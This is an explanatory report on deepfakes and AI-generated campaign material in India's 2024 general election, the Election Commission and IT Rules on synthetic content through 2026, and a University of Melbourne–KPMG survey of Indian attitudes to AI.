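# Deepfakes in India's 2024 general election and Indian public opinion on AI

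## How AI was used in the 2024 campaign, and how much of it voters saw

India's 2024 general election chose the members of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. Voting ran in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June, with results on 4 June. About 969 million people were eligible to vote, and some 642 million did. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) sought a third consecutive term against an opposition alliance led by the Indian National Congress. Regional parties were also important. The Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) governed Delhi, and two rival parties, the DMK and the AIADMK, have long dominated the southern state of Tamil Nadu. The BJP lost its majority but stayed in office with coalition partners.

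Much of the campaign ran through the messaging service WhatsApp, which has more than 500 million users in India. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024) explains that WhatsApp messages are encrypted, so only the sender and recipient can read them, and that the service has no public interface through which researchers could collect data. Outsiders learn what circulates there mainly when users hand over their own messages.

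Synthetic content means images, audio or video made or substantially altered with AI, whether or not to deceive. A deepfake is synthetic content that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. A voice clone is AI-generated speech that imitates a particular person. A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI, by cutting or relabelling material or removing its context. Authorised synthetic content is AI-made content of a politician that the politician or their party commissioned or approved.

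### What the parties commissioned

Divyendra Singh Jadoun, a 31-year-old from the small town of Pushkar in Rajasthan, became the public face of the deepfake trade. He taught himself to code during the pandemic, ran an Instagram account called The Indian Deepfaker, and by May 2024 had a nine-person company, Polymath Synthetic Media Solutions. In *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India* (Shukla, 2024), he said that work that used to take him seven days could now be done with a face swap in under three minutes for less than $5. Parties mostly hired him through public relations agencies and consultants, according to Index on Censorship (2024).

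A personalised video starts with footage of the politician and a list of names and phone numbers. Voice-cloning software produces a greeting to each recipient by name in the politician's voice, and lip-matching software adjusts the mouth to fit the words. The party then sends the videos over WhatsApp. *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* (Gupta and Mathews, 2024) describes how BJP volunteers in Rajasthan received such videos from a party leader. Some BJP workers also sent individual voters videos about the government benefits those voters had received, with a request for their vote.

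Phone calls were made through a similar process, but the AI could also converse with the voter. Older automated calls play a recording or prompt the listener to press a key. In the sample that Jadoun showed Shukla, an AI agent addressed the voter by name in the voter's language and asked about the constituency's problems. Such systems transcribe the voter's reply, compose an answer with a language model and speak it in the cloned voice.

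AI appealed to campaigns because it was cheap. Jadoun said in an interview for *Generative AI and Its Influence on India's 2024 Elections* (Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon, 2024) that about half a million personalised calls and messages cost under $60,000, or 12 cents each. By comparison, a two-day event with the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi in 2018 had cost party workers around $1.2 million. Shakti Singh Rathore, a BJP member in Ajmer, spent $24,000 on AI videos and calls to reach 1.2 million people, or 2 cents each. Jadoun's figure comes from a seller, and neither his figure nor Rathore's measures how many people watched or listened with any attention. Naveen Kumar, a political analyst interviewed for the same paper, thought the calls were no substitute for a candidate who comes to the door with folded hands.

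Authorised content could still mislead recipients. Rathore's material carried no AI disclaimer, and Dhanuraj and colleagues note that voters often did not know they were talking to a machine. The AAP did label the voice clones it used to release messages from Arvind Kejriwal, Delhi's chief minister, while he was in jail.

In Tamil Nadu the parties used the same tools to recreate dead politicians. M. Karunanidhi, who led the DMK and was the state's chief minister for two decades, died in 2018. In January 2024 a recreation of him appeared on video at the party's youth wing conference, wearing his familiar yellow scarf and dark glasses. Senthil Nayagam, founder of the company Muonium AI, told Shukla that his Karunanidhi video began as a film-industry commission for a private book launch, then spread and became political. In February the AIADMK's official X account posted a minute of audio in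 the voice of J. Jayalalithaa, the film star turned party leader who died in 2016, asking for support for her successor. A third recreation showed the late H. Vasanthakumar endorsing his son, who was standing for his father's old seat. Such content counts as authorised if the party or family approves it, but Gupta and Mathews object that the people it depicts could not agree to it.

Parties also used AI for more ordinary purposes, including translation and jokes. The BJP used Bhashini, a government-built tool, to translate Modi's Hindi speeches into eight other languages. Congress put Modi's face and a clone of his voice into a music video titled "Chor" (thief), and the BJP responded with a patriotic song in the synthetic voice of a singer who had died in 2008.

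Accounts of the election often put party spending on this material at $50 million. The figure appears to come from an article that the technology news site Rest of World published on 30 April 2024, with a month of voting still to come. Outlook India's *Deepfakes Take Center Stage In India's Elections* credits that site with the estimate that parties "may be spending up to $50 million". On 24 May Shukla wrote "over $50 million". On 11 June Shukla and Schneier (2024), in *Indian election was awash in deepfakes*, wrote that parties had "spent an estimated US$50 million", and in November Dhanuraj and colleagues cited Shukla and Schneier. Later authors thus turned a possible maximum into a minimum, and then into an estimate of money already spent, without adding any party's accounts or a breakdown by supplier. The figure is best treated as a mid-campaign guess at the size of the market. Even at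 face value, it is about 0.3% of the $16 billion that the Centre for Media Studies, an Indian non-profit, expected the whole election to cost.

### Fakes meant to deceive

The best-known deepfakes of the campaign showed film actors. In April, a 30-second clip of Aamir Khan and a 41-second clip of Ranveer Singh spread online. In both, the actor appeared to say that Modi had broken his campaign promises and failed on the economy over two terms. The clips ended with the Congress election symbol and the slogan "Vote for Justice, Vote for Congress". BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, identified the voices as AI clones. Both actors filed police complaints, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during elections* (2024). In late September, Gupta and Mathews wrote that there had been no official update on either complaint.

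Asia Financial reported that the two clips had drawn more than half a million views on social media. That is roughly one view for every 1,900 eligible voters. The count excludes any views on WhatsApp and includes people who watched because the news had told them the clips were fake.

At least three voice clones circulated in Delhi in the days before it voted on 25 May, in the sixth phase, according to *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones* (Rebelo, 2024). Two were videos in which the cloned voices of Hindi news anchors read out invented polls, with graphics, that put the AAP's Mahabal Mishra ahead in West Delhi. The third purported to be a leaked phone call between the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee and Swati Maliwal, a member of parliament's upper house. Maliwal had accused an aide to Kejriwal, the AAP's leader and Delhi's chief minister, of assaulting her at Kejriwal's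 residence, which the AAP denied. Rebelo found that the fake call was used to attack Rathee, Kejriwal and Kejriwal's wife.

All of these fakes depended on sound. So did a clip that Gupta and Mathews describe, in which a cloned voice swore Rahul Gandhi in as prime minister while the election was still going on. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a WhatsApp tipline that an alliance of Indian fact-checkers opened in March 2024, received hundreds of audio and video files from the public. Its head, Raina (2024), reported in *Year of elections* that fewer of them were deepfakes than videos manipulated with a synthetic audio track. She explained that such fakes are hard to count because detection tools are less reliable on speech than on faces, and background music or noise makes the tools even less reliable. Labels also complicate the count, since her unit classifies a video with an AI voice but no AI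 pictures as a "cheapfake".

### Counting it

Several groups tried to measure how common AI-made material was. Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard studied WhatsApp messages and published their results in *Nature* in June 2024. Project Shakti, a Google-backed collaboration of more than 300 journalists, pooled fact-checks from at least 50 newsrooms. BOOM reviewed its own output in its *2024 Elections Report*. Dhanuraj and colleagues searched the news for AI cases, and the German Council on Foreign Relations presents their data.

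| Count | What it looked through | Period | What was AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp study, as Gupta and Mathews report it | 1,858 viral messages from 500 mobile internet users in Uttar Pradesh | Probably before the vote | About 1% |
| Project Shakti, from the Forum on Information and Democracy | Content that member newsrooms fact-checked | April to June 2024 | 2% |
| BOOM, from Jacob | 258 election fact-checks | 2024 general election | 12 items (4.7%) |
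| Dhanuraj and colleagues | 1,536 news articles | January to June 2024 | 62 separate cases |

These percentages are shares of different things, so averaging them would not show how much of what voters saw was made with AI.

Only the WhatsApp study began from messages on people's phones, and it found fewer than two dozen AI-made items. A draft by Garimella, in *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, describes what appears to be an earlier stage of the same project, using messages from August to October 2023, more than five months before anyone voted. If the published figure rests on the same collection, it describes the long run-up to the election and not the campaign. For the draft, about 400 volunteers from three villages in central and northern India donated data from more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups. From over a million pieces of content, Garimella kept some 2,000 that WhatsApp had labelled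 "forwarded many times", meaning they had passed through a chain of at least five forwards. He found fewer than a dozen AI items among them.

Garimella also saw later material, and during the voting he told a reporter that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated, according to BusinessWorld's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. But his volunteers were a convenience sample, and he cautions in the draft that wider prevalence remains uncertain. Annotators also checked the text, images, audio and video by eye and ear, and found mostly AI-generated pictures and video. They may well have missed some voice clones, given Raina's account of how hard synthetic speech is to detect.

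The percentages from Project Shakti and BOOM are shares of the content that journalists thought worth checking. Most of what voters read is never checked, because it is true, trivial or unreported. The percentages therefore give some indication of the make-up of falsehood but almost none of voters' exposure to it. They also depend on how editors classify items. Nine of BOOM's 12 AI items were voice clones and three were deepfakes, so an outlet that classified cloned audio as a "cheapfake" would have reported a quarter of BOOM's figure. Dividing the 62 cases by the 1,536 articles would not give a useful percentage either, because one fake can generate fifty articles and the cases include harmless novelties, such as an AI newsreader wishing Bengalis a happy Holi.

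The larger gap is that nearly all of this leaves out the material that politicians authorised. A video that greets one voter by name does not get forwarded many times, a phone call leaves nothing to forward, and a fact-checker has no reason to look into a message that the politician approved. Yet most voters who encountered AI in the campaign probably did so through this material. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, reports more than 50 million cloned-voice calls in two months. Even if each call had reached a different person, they would have reached only about one eligible voter in twenty, but the number of calls is a hundred times the recorded views of the two actor clips.

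Groups with quite different methods agree that fakes made without AI, known as cheapfakes, far outnumbered AI fakes in the false content that people caught. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reports that one Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheapfakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes.

### Why the flood did not come

AI was used for voter outreach and political memes in the 2024 campaign, according to the technology reporter Nilesh Christopher, although "basically everybody thought deepfakes were going to have this scorched earth future." He was interviewed for *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), the fullest study of the campaign's use of AI. The paper draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India. The 37 in India were interviewed between 3 and 21 June 2024, just after the vote, and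 included political consultants, influencers, AI suppliers, fact-checkers and journalists.

Daepp and colleagues argue that the word "deepfake" had led observers to look for the wrong thing. They sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether the AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks. A "soft fake" is obvious flattery, such as the viral clip of Modi dancing like a rapper. An "auth fake" is hidden flattery, such as a speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's approval. A "deep roast" is obvious mockery. They use "deepfake" only for attacks that hide the AI, which is narrower than the usual sense, and they saw relatively few of those. One consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, said his team had deliberately made an image more cartoonish so that nobody would think it was real, and the message still got across.

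The sources disagree about why people who could have deceived voters mostly chose not to. The Forum on Information and Democracy argues that the tools handled regional languages and accents badly and that sophisticated deepfakes cost too much. Daepp and colleagues think the constraints were mainly social. Suppliers feared arrest and defamation suits, influencers feared losing accounts they had spent years building, and a fake spreads only if it fits what people already believe. The researchers cite Jadoun, who stopped making deepfakes for a while after one of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal. When he took political clients, he put a visible watermark on his work.

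The social explanation seems stronger than the technical one, at least for Hindi. A face swap cost less than $5, and the makers of the Delhi clones imitated Hindi newsreaders without difficulty. Fact-checkers also told Daepp and colleagues that misuse of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service, dropped once it charged $1 a month. The fee was too small to deter anyone, so the drop was presumably because paying by card identified the user. For smaller languages, the technical limits may have mattered more.

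Still, people who sell synthetic media have every reason to describe themselves as scrupulous. Jadoun told Dhanuraj and colleagues that he received some 200 requests during the election, a significant proportion of them from politicians who wanted a rival's face on sexually explicit material. Another client wanted a poor-quality fake of his own candidate, to use as an excuse if a damaging real video surfaced. Jadoun says he refused. Someone less visible might have agreed, and Daepp and colleagues accept that fear of the law or of disgrace does little to restrain anonymous accounts. They also report that an influencer described using ChatGPT to vary the wording of coordinated posts so that fact-checkers would not notice a paid campaign, a use that counts of fake videos would miss.

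None of these studies measured an effect on votes. Shukla and Schneier call the parties' AI outreach "largely successful" but did not test this, and Dhanuraj and colleagues found no hard evidence that misinformation during the campaign had affected voters. A test would need to compare voters who received a voice-cloned call with similar voters who did not. The BJP's surprise loss of its majority cannot show whether AI changed votes, and neither can the spread of any one clip.

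Later state elections gave some reason to doubt that reputation keeps parties honest. BOOM reported that hours before Maharashtra voted on 20 November 2024, the BJP's official X account posted at least three AI-generated audio clips of fake conversations involving the opposition. Anonymous users had spread the same kind of cheap audio in Delhi six months earlier, but this time a party posted it under its own name. By the 2025 Bihar election, parties had less need of a supplier like Jadoun. BOOM's *Loudspeakers To Language Models* describes a party team that made its AI content in-house with free tools, using seven or eight video editors and a social media staff of 100. The team said it reached nearly 70 million users a month, a self-reported figure that is close to the state's entire electorate and should be treated with caution. No counts comparable to those from 2024 are available for Bihar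 or the 2026 state elections, so it is unclear whether AI's share of election falsehoods has grown.

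## The Election Commission's advisories on synthetic content

In late April 2024 a clip spread in which Amit Shah, the home minister, appeared to promise to end reservations (quotas in public jobs and education) for lower castes and tribal groups. The footage came from a rally in Telangana a year earlier, where Shah had promised to abolish the state's quota for Muslims. Someone had cut and rejoined his words to change which groups the promise applied to. This requires only ordinary editing software, which makes the clip a cheapfake. News reports often called it a deepfake anyway, including a wire story that LatestLY published as *Remove fake content within 3 hours, EC tells political parties*.

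Delhi Police opened a case on 28 April, summoned Telangana's Congress chief minister, and in early May arrested Arun Reddy, a Congress social media organiser. Police in Gujarat and Assam also made arrests. The police acted under ordinary criminal law, before the Election Commission had instructed parties on deepfakes.

### What stands behind an advisory

An advisory is a letter in which a public authority tells parties or platforms what it expects of them. The Commission can issue one under Article 324 of the constitution, which puts it in charge of elections. Courts have interpreted the article as letting the Commission act on matters that election law does not cover. But no statute sets a penalty for ignoring an advisory.

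The Commission also relies on the Model Code of Conduct, a set of rules for parties and candidates that applies from the day it announces an election. The Code is not a statute either, and a court cannot convict anyone of breaking it. The Commission can censure a politician, bar them from campaigning for a few days or, in extreme cases, suspend a party's official recognition.

Courts can enforce the laws that the advisories cite. Criminal courts can punish forgery and impersonation by computer. Under the Representation of the People Act, a false statement about a candidate's character can be a "corrupt practice", and a High Court can annul the winner's election for it, but only if someone files a petition after the vote.

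The IT Rules are also law, but they bind platforms, not political parties. A platform that neglects its duties under them risks losing its "safe harbour", the protection from liability for users' posts in section 79 of the IT Act. Section 69A separately lets the government order posts blocked on specified grounds, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026).

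The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) also issues advisories, which have weaker standing than their tone suggests. In March 2026 it proposed a rule that would require platforms to follow its written advisories as a condition of safe harbour. MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026) describes the change as "clarificatory and procedural", but the Ministry would have little reason to add the rule if platforms already had to obey every advisory. The rule was still a proposal on 22 August, when an official discussed it for Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). It covers only the Ministry's advisories to platforms, so it would not change the standing of the Election Commission's advisories to parties.

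### The advisories of 2024 and 2025

Before the Election Commission acted, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued its own advisory. On 1 March 2024 it told platforms to get government permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested, and to mark synthetic content with a permanent identifier. It also warned them not to let AI tools threaten the integrity of elections. Start-ups and investors protested, and on 15 March the Ministry issued a replacement that dropped the permission requirement but still required synthetic content to be marked. Both advisories were addressed to platforms and AI companies, so they placed no new obligations on political parties that posted deepfakes.

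The Commission wrote to the parties on 6 May, after the Delhi High Court had directed it to consider the risk from deepfakes. About a third of constituencies had already voted, and the third of the seven phases was the next day. TaxGuru's *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024) reproduces the letter, most of which lists existing law. The Commission pointed out that it had applied the Model Code to social media since 2013. Deceiving voters was already against the rules, which partly answers the charge that the Commission acted late. But the deadline for removing deepfakes was new, and it came too late for voters in the first two phases.

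The Election Commission told parties not to use social media to share synthetic material that passes as real and deceives people, or let their own accounts carry deepfakes that break existing law. A party had to take down such a deepfake within three hours of noticing it, and also had to identify and warn the person responsible. The Commission did not specify who would give notice or how anyone would check when the three hours began. A party could report fake accounts and unlawful posts by others to the platform, and then to the Grievance Appellate Committee, which hears appeals against platforms' decisions.

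The Commission did not require labels at first, so a party could keep sending voters greetings in its leader's cloned voice without telling them it was cloned, as long as nobody could show dishonest intent. On 16 January 2025, before the Delhi state election, the Commission required parties to label material that AI had generated or significantly altered as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". Advertisements also needed a disclaimer, according to The Federal's *Delhi election* (2025). Days before the Commission introduced these rules, Delhi Police had opened a case against the AAP over AI videos of Modi and Shah, according to Joy's *Delhi Assembly Elections 2025*.

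The earlier labelling rule set no minimum size, so a party could comply with tiny print. On 24 October 2025, thirteen days before voting began in Bihar, the Commission required labels to cover at least 10% of the visible area, or the first 10% of an audio clip. On video, the label must appear at the top of the screen. The caption or metadata must also name whoever made the material, according to The Morung Express' *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated*. Parties must keep internal records of their AI material, and they still have three hours to remove misleading content from official channels. Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) adds that the advisory applies to all elections "until further orders", so the Commission no longer has to issue a new one mid-campaign.

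The October advisory also forbids unlawful content that misrepresents a person's identity, appearance or voice without their consent in a way that would deceive voters. It is unclear who could consent to a clone of a dead politician such as Karunanidhi.

The Commission's 2024 letter covered false information of any kind, but the 2025 labelling duties apply only to synthetic or AI-altered material. They do not cover the more common cheapfakes, such as the Shah clip.

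### From draft to binding rules

MeitY published draft amendments to the IT Rules on 22 October 2025, two days before the Commission's advisory. The draft used the same 10% figure and would require large platforms to ask users whether an upload was synthetic and to check the answer with technical tools, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed rules for AI generated content amid deepfake concerns* (2025). The public had until 6 November to comment.

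The Ministry issued the final rules on 10 February 2026 and they took effect on 20 February, giving platforms ten days to prepare (Hogan Lovells, *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, 2026). The rules kept the duty to ask and check but replaced the 10% minimum label size with a requirement that labels be clear and prominent. The Election Commission's advisory therefore sets a measurable label size but carries no penalty, while the legally binding rules set a vaguer standard.

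The rules apply to audio and visual material created or altered with "a computer resource" so that it passes for a real person or event. That wording isn't limited to AI, so it could plausibly cover a deceptive splice like the Shah clip, although routine edits such as cropping are exempt. Translation is also exempt, which makes it somewhat unclear whether the rules cover a speech dubbed in the speaker's cloned voice.

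Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to act on a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official. For complaints about impersonation, nudity or morphed images, they have two hours, down from 24. MeitY's *IT (Intermediary Guidelines & Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a set of questions and answers for platforms, gives the example of a deceptive video that must be removed by 2 p.m. if notice arrives at 11 a.m. Platforms must also use reasonable technical measures to stop some material from appearing, including deceptive impersonations and invented events such as election violence.

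Suppose a party's official account posts a 60-second audio message during a campaign in the cloned voice of the party's leader, who approved it. The account also posts a realistic video of a rival confessing to a bribe the rival never took.

| Text | Leader's audio message | Fake video of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, May 2024 | Party may post it without a label unless it dishonestly deceives | Party must not post it; must remove it within three hours of noticing it and warn the person responsible |
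| Commission, January 2025 | Party must label it, at no set length | Party must label it, and the earlier ban on deceptive deepfakes still counts against it |
| Commission, October 2025 | Party must give the first six seconds to the label, name the maker and keep a record | Party must not post it even with a label, since the rival did not consent and voters would be misled |
| IT Rules, February 2026 | Platform must ask whether it is synthetic, check, and attach a notice and an identifier | Platform must try to block it; must remove it within three hours of an official notice or two hours of the rival's complaint |

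On a vertical video 1,920 pixels high, the October label would be a full-width strip 192 pixels deep. The audio rule works less well for the AI phone calls that campaigns used in 2024, because no one can work out the first 10% of a conversation without knowing in advance how long it will last.

### What happened in Bihar and in the 2026 elections

Before the October advisory, a labelled AI video led to a police case during the Bihar campaign. On 10 September 2025 the state unit of Congress posted a 36-second AI video on X in which a character resembling Modi's late mother criticises his politics. The video carried the words "AI GENERATED", according to The Free Press Journal's *Patna High Court asks Congress to remove AI video*. Sanket Gupta of the Delhi BJP complained to the police two days later. The next day they opened a case against unnamed persons on charges that included forgery and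 defamation, BOOM's *FIR Filed Against Congress for AI Clip on PM Modi, Late Mother* reported. Congress replied that the video showed a mother educating her son and was not meant to be disrespectful, according to NDTV's *Case filed over AI-generated video by Congress on PM Modi, his mother*.

The Patna High Court told Congress to remove the video about a week after it was posted. The Commission was only one of the respondents, according to The Pioneer's *Patna HC directs Congress to remove AI-generated PM video*. It had not yet announced the election, so the Model Code did not apply. Few viewers can have thought that Modi's dead mother was really speaking, but the case suggests that a label gives a party little protection when the objection is to the message.

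The Commission responded publicly when it was itself the target. In August, it stamped a Congress AI video about stolen voting rights "Misleading", as IANS reported in *ECI slams AI-generated video by Congress as 'misleading' attempt*. Such a rebuttal is quick, but it does not remove the video.

An early complaint under the October advisory came within a day. The BJP's Bindhayachal Rai asked the Commission to act on an AI video that Tejashwi Yadav, leader of the opposition RJD, had allegedly posted on his official Facebook page to defame the chief minister, according to IANS's *BJP files complaint against Tejashwi Yadav over AI-generated video*. India has no official record of synthetic-media complaints and their outcomes, so voters cannot look up how long such a post stayed online or whether anyone was penalized for it.

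By 29 October, the Bihar police's Economic Offences Unit had opened 21 cases over inflammatory or misleading election posts, six of them about AI deepfakes. It sent platforms takedown notices for 17 deepfake links and recommended two for blocking under section 69A. Platforms removed 184 links and posts of all kinds after notices from the unit, according to Patna Press' *EOU Files FIRs Against BJP, Congress and RJD for Hate Posts* (2025). These are mid-campaign totals, and the cases may not lead to convictions, but they show that the threat of prosecution was real and came from criminal and election law.

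Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry voted in April 2026, with the new IT Rules in force. The Commission announced the elections on 15 March, and by 19 April officials had acted on more than 11,000 posts and links, or over 300 a day, according to the Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026). Acting on a post can mean rebutting it as well as removing it. The total includes breaches of the Model Code, threats to public order and false claims about the voting process, and the Commission gave no separate figure for AI content and no removal times.

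The Commission can evidently measure response times, since the same press note reports that officials took less than 100 minutes to resolve 96% of some 323,000 complaints made through its C-Vigil app. Without a similar figure for synthetic content, the 11,000 posts are evidence of effort but not of compliance with the three-hour limit. Misleading material still circulated during the same elections, and *Assembly Polls 2026* (Rizwan, 2026) describes edited videos, recycled footage and AI-generated content.

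### Anonymous accounts, WhatsApp and satire

The Commission's three-hour rule applies to official party accounts, but the fakes that drew the most attention in 2024, of film actors and newsreaders, did not come from those accounts. By 2026 the Commission had partly closed this gap. It told platforms to act within three hours on misleading AI content from anyone, and state officers with powers under the IT Act pursued such posts. A notice from such an officer can trigger the binding deadline in the IT Rules, which an advisory alone cannot do.

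Synthetic content remains much harder to police on WhatsApp. The company cannot check encrypted messages for synthetic voices, and deleting a public post does not remove copies that people have already forwarded. The next large test comes in 2027, when seven states, including Uttar Pradesh and Punjab, vote. Intelligence officials expect hostile groups to favour AI videos of top politicians, according to Nanjappa (2026), in *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur*. These groups have no reason to label their videos because they don't have official accounts to lose.

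Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, warns that the short deadline will make platforms rely on automated filters that remove legitimate parody and political commentary along with the fakes. The Week's *From draft to notification* (2026) objects that the rules push platforms towards monitoring everything users post, and that people may stop noticing labels if they see them everywhere. According to Singh, officials reply that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral, and that labels help users tell real content from synthetic.

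Both sides have a point about speed, since a fake released the night before a vote can mislead voters within three hours. The danger to satire seems greater, however, because the people who complain are so often politicians in office. In November 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of AI-generated AAP posts that showed the city's BJP chief minister, Rekha Gupta, as a liquor vendor, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi HC orders removal of AAP's AI-generated posts* (2026). Webindia123's *Delhi HC orders removal of AI-generated videos targeting Rekha Gupta* (2026) reported the court's view that satire must not inflict "an irreparable wound" on a person's dignity. A test of dignity is much wider than a test of deception because it can cover a joke that fooled nobody.

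Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December that MeitY had asked platforms to share government takedown notices, including the alleged violation, with affected users. This does not cover blocking orders under section 69A. MeitY made the request in another advisory, so platforms may be free to ignore it unless MeitY has brought its March proposal into force.

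## What the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey found in India

Five months after the 2024 Lok Sabha results, researchers at the University of Melbourne began surveying people in 47 countries about AI. Respondents in India were among the most trusting of AI and about as concerned about its risks as respondents elsewhere. The Indian respondents were all online and nearly nine in ten had a degree, so their answers don't reliably show what Indians as a whole think.

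### How the survey worked

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with 1,001 to 1,098 in each country. The respondents came from the survey company Dynata's online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. The researchers matched each national sample to official statistics on gender, age and region, but not to figures on education or income.

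For most of the questions about trust, risks and regulation, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four subjects: generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote staff, or AI systems in general. About 250 Indians answered on each subject. When opinion is evenly split, a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about six percentage points, compared with three for the full thousand. The real uncertainty is larger because an online panel is not a random sample. People in 42 of the 47 countries trusted medical AI most, and the national percentages combine all four groups, so a figure for "trust in AI" partly reflects trust in medical AI.

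The global figures also need some care because they average 47 national samples of about the same size, which gives Estonia about as much weight as India despite its far smaller population.

KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the study. Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team conducted the research independently, with feedback from an advisory group that included KPMG staff. KPMG sells advice on AI, and its commercial interest is easier to see in the presentation than in the data. On KPMG's Indian website, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) tells business leaders about "rising public expectations for strong AI regulation and governance" and offers the firm's services further down. But the share of people who thought regulation necessary did not rise in the 17 countries that the team surveyed in both 2022 and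 2024. It was 71% both times.

### High trust and ordinary concern

The table compares the Indian results with the averages for all 47 countries. Most of the Indian percentages come from the country summary of the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025).

| Share of respondents who | India | All 47 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Are willing to trust AI | 76% | 46% |
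| Accept or approve of AI | 90% | 72% |
| Use AI regularly or semi-regularly | 92% | 66% |
| Expect a range of benefits | 94% | 83% |
| Think the benefits outweigh the risks | 55% | 42% |
| Are concerned about negative outcomes | 78% | 79% |
| Have experienced or seen negative outcomes | 54% | 43% |
| Worry that AI content or bots manipulate elections | 64% | 64% |
| Say AI regulation is needed | 48% | 70% |
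| Think current safeguards are adequate | 73% | 43% |
| Want laws and action against AI misinformation | 87% | 87% |

Only Nigerians, at 79%, were more willing than Indians to trust AI, and India and Nigeria tied for the highest use. Some of the survey's categories are broad, with "semi-regular" use including opening a chatbot every few months and "accept" including people who accept AI only moderately. But the same definitions apply in every country, so they do not explain why India scores so far above the average.

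Indians were about as concerned about the risks of AI as people elsewhere. On a scale from 1 to 5, Indian respondents rated AI's risks at 3.4 on average, the same as Americans. They rated its benefits at 4.0, compared with 3.1 among Americans. Indian respondents who trust AI have therefore usually considered what could go wrong, but expect greater benefits.

The most common problem Indians reported with AI was a loss of human interaction, which 60% said they had experienced or observed. At work, 81% said they had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, compared with 66% globally, and 73% said they had made mistakes because of AI, compared with 56% globally. These admissions of careless use suggest that some of their trust in AI is misplaced.

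In the survey, 64% of Indian respondents said they were concerned that AI-generated content or bots were manipulating elections, the same as the average across the 47 countries. The question was not specific to the Lok Sabha election or to deepfakes that respondents had seen. Indians were also close to the average in their doubts about online material, which 71% of them and 70% of all respondents found hard to trust because it might be AI-generated. India had just held a vote in which parties used AI widely in outreach, though AI was fairly rare among the falsehoods that fact-checkers caught. The survey gives no sign that the 2024 campaign left Indians unusually alarmed, but without a comparable question from before the election, it cannot rule out a rise in concern.

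Gillespie and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers from all countries to see which attitudes best predicted trust in AI. The strongest predictor combined a belief that existing safeguards are adequate with confidence in the organisations that build and use AI. When that measure rose by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average), trust rose by 0.62 of a standard deviation. The figure for expected benefits was 0.23. Concern about risks, though widespread, lowered trust by only 0.08.

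India fits this pattern well. Respondents there rated the adequacy of safeguards at 5.3 out of 7 on average, the highest of any country, while the American average was 3.4. But the researchers warn that their model cannot show that good safeguards cause trust, because everyone answered all the questions in one sitting. People inclined to trust institutions will probably rate both the safeguards and the technology highly.

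### Against regulation, for laws

India was the only country where fewer than half of respondents said AI regulation was needed. The next lowest figure was 57%, in the United Arab Emirates. Most Indian respondents also agreed that there was already too much AI regulation, as did most respondents in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. But 87% of Indian respondents wanted laws and other action against AI-generated misinformation.

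This is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' previous survey, from late 2022 and reported in *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2023), found that 47% of Indians thought regulation necessary, again the lowest figure of any country surveyed. Yet between 81% and 85% supported each form of regulation the survey offered: by industry, by government or existing regulators, by a dedicated AI regulator, or by industry and government together. Taken literally, these answers mean that at least a third of the sample supported some form of regulation without saying that regulation was necessary.

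The researchers did not test why, so what follows is conjecture.

People may have understood "regulation is needed" to mean that more regulation is needed. Someone who thinks the existing rules are adequate, as 73% of Indians did, could reasonably say no and still want the government to keep enforcing them. Indians were also much more likely to say they knew of AI rules in their country, at 41% against 17% globally. It is unclear which rules they had in mind. In late 2024 India had government advisories on AI and general laws against forgery and impersonation, but its binding labelling rules for synthetic content came more than a year later.

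The two questions also differed in subject, as the one on regulation was about whichever kind of AI the respondent had been assigned, and the one on misinformation was about fakes. A person could consistently want a law against deepfakes and no regulation of hospital software. This accounts for the 2024 answers but explains little about those from 2022, when people endorsed regulators for the same kind of AI that many of them had not said needed regulating.

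The make-up of the sample must account for some of the gap. Across all countries, young people, high earners and people with AI training were less likely to want regulation, and the Indian respondents had an average age of 38 and a lot of AI training. But this cannot easily account for all of the gap, because 54% of high earners worldwide said regulation was needed, which is above the Indian figure.

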